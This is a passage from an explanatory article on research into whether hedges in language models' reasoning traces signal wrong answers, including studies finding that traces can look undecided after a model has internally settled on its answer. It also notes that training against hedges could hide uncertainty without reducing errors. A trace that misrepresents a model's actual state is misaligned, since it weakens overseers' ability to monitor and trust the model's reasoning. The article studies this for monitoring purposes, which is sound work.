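A trace with six hedges and two phrases such as "let me check" scores 2, while one with six hedges and five such phrases scores 1. A higher ratio should mean more unresolved doubt. The team built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without using information about which answers were right.

The study tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. It used full traces from two Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models, but only summaries of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, because the companies provided nothing more.

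| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.70 |
| Stated confidence | 0.75 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.75 |
| Ratio and stated confidence combined | 0.79 |

The ratio was as informative as stated confidence, and combining them helped, so the wording of the trace contains information that stated confidence lacks. The ratio worked slightly better on full traces (0.77) than on summaries (0.73). Its average ranged from 0.73 to 0.79 across the three tests, but all three were much easier for these models than Humanity's Last Exam was for the models of early 2025.

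The absence of hedges was more informative than their presence. About a quarter of the traces contained no hedges, and 96.1% of those answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. When a trace contained at least one hedge, the answer was still right about 75% of the time.

These pooled figures partly reflect differences between models. Claude produced traces without hedges for 53% of questions and was right on 98% of those. Qwen3 4B produced them for only 4% of questions. Gemini produced them for 7 questions in total and got 4 right. A developer would need to test the rule on each model before relying on it.

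Pandey and colleagues also checked the 54 hedge-free answers marked wrong. They blamed 46 on grading errors or ambiguous questions, and raised their estimate of accuracy to 99.4%. This correction could only raise the estimate, because they did not check whether any of the answers marked right were wrong.

### Why a trace may reveal more than the answer

Hedges in traces appear to be more informative than hedges in final answers, for which *Wrong with Confidence* found an AUROC of only 0.56. The comparison is rough because the questions and most of the models differed. A better test would count the hedges in both the trace and the final answer of each response.

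A model's reasoning trace and its final answer are likely to differ in how they express uncertainty. The trace is usually much longer and can include failed attempts, contradictory results and the point where the model settles for a guess. Raters who see only the final answer may also reward it for sounding sure, while developers often reward reasoning only for leading to the right answer, so training does not particularly favor confident wording in the trace.

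But this kind of training does not reward a trace for expressing doubt accurately either. If a developer rewarded traces with few hedges, a model could learn to hedge less without making fewer mistakes. Pandey and colleagues note that they did not test how well their method works after such changes in style.

### Displayed and internal uncertainty

A trace can also sound undecided after the model has effectively settled on an answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used three methods to predict the final answer from an unfinished trace:

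- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the model's internal state, estimated the probability of each answer.
- The researchers interrupted the model and made it answer immediately.
- Another language model read the trace so far and judged whether it had reached an answer.

If the first two methods can identify the answer well before a reader of the trace can, the trace does not show how settled the model is. The team calls this performative reasoning. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe gave one answer a probability of over 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times.

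The mismatch was larger on easier questions. The team measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose during the trace and how fast the accuracy of the language model reading the text rose, with 0 meaning equal rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on a general knowledge test and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. A trace may therefore be a better guide to a model's uncertainty when the model needs the reasoning to find the answer.

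Expressions of doubt were still related to internal uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps in which DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 4.5% in other traces. They write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large changes in belief, which seems too strong for a ratio of about two to one.

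The timing was also inconsistent. On the general knowledge test, DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to reconsider after a change in its internal prediction, but not on the science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, expressions of doubt tended to come before the change. A reader can learn something from how often a trace expresses doubt, but cannot assume the model was changing its mind each time it wrote "wait".

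*Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account from Goodfire, the AI company where most of the team worked, explains that "performative" does not imply deception. A model that has learned to write long traces may just keep writing after it no longer needs to.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three other models. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer and looked for the sentence that most increased its confidence. Gemma 4 26B usually reached this point after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Hedging and rechecking remained common afterwards, but the answer hardly changed. Unlike Boppana and colleagues, Scalena's team found that the type of model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. Scalena's team had excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning,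 which may explain part of the disagreement.

To test whether the later text mattered, they altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the changes came after the turning point and 61% when they came before it. But when they altered half the numbers after the turning point, it kept its answer in only 72% of cases, so the later text had some effect. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake.

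A hedge that has no effect on the answer can still be a sign that the answer is wrong. A model may have learned to write "maybe" on the kinds of problem it often gets wrong, whether or not it is still undecided when it writes the word. The probes and interruptions in these two studies measure how settled the model's answer is, while the earlier studies measure whether the answer is right.

Researchers could connect the two by counting the hedges before and after a model settles on its answer and testing which count better predicts errors. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) describes a related method for models that process images as well as text. The method cuts a trace just before a word such as "wait" and again just after the sentence containing it, and measures the model's stated confidence in the same answer at both points. If the confidence does not change, the hesitation probably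 had little effect on it.
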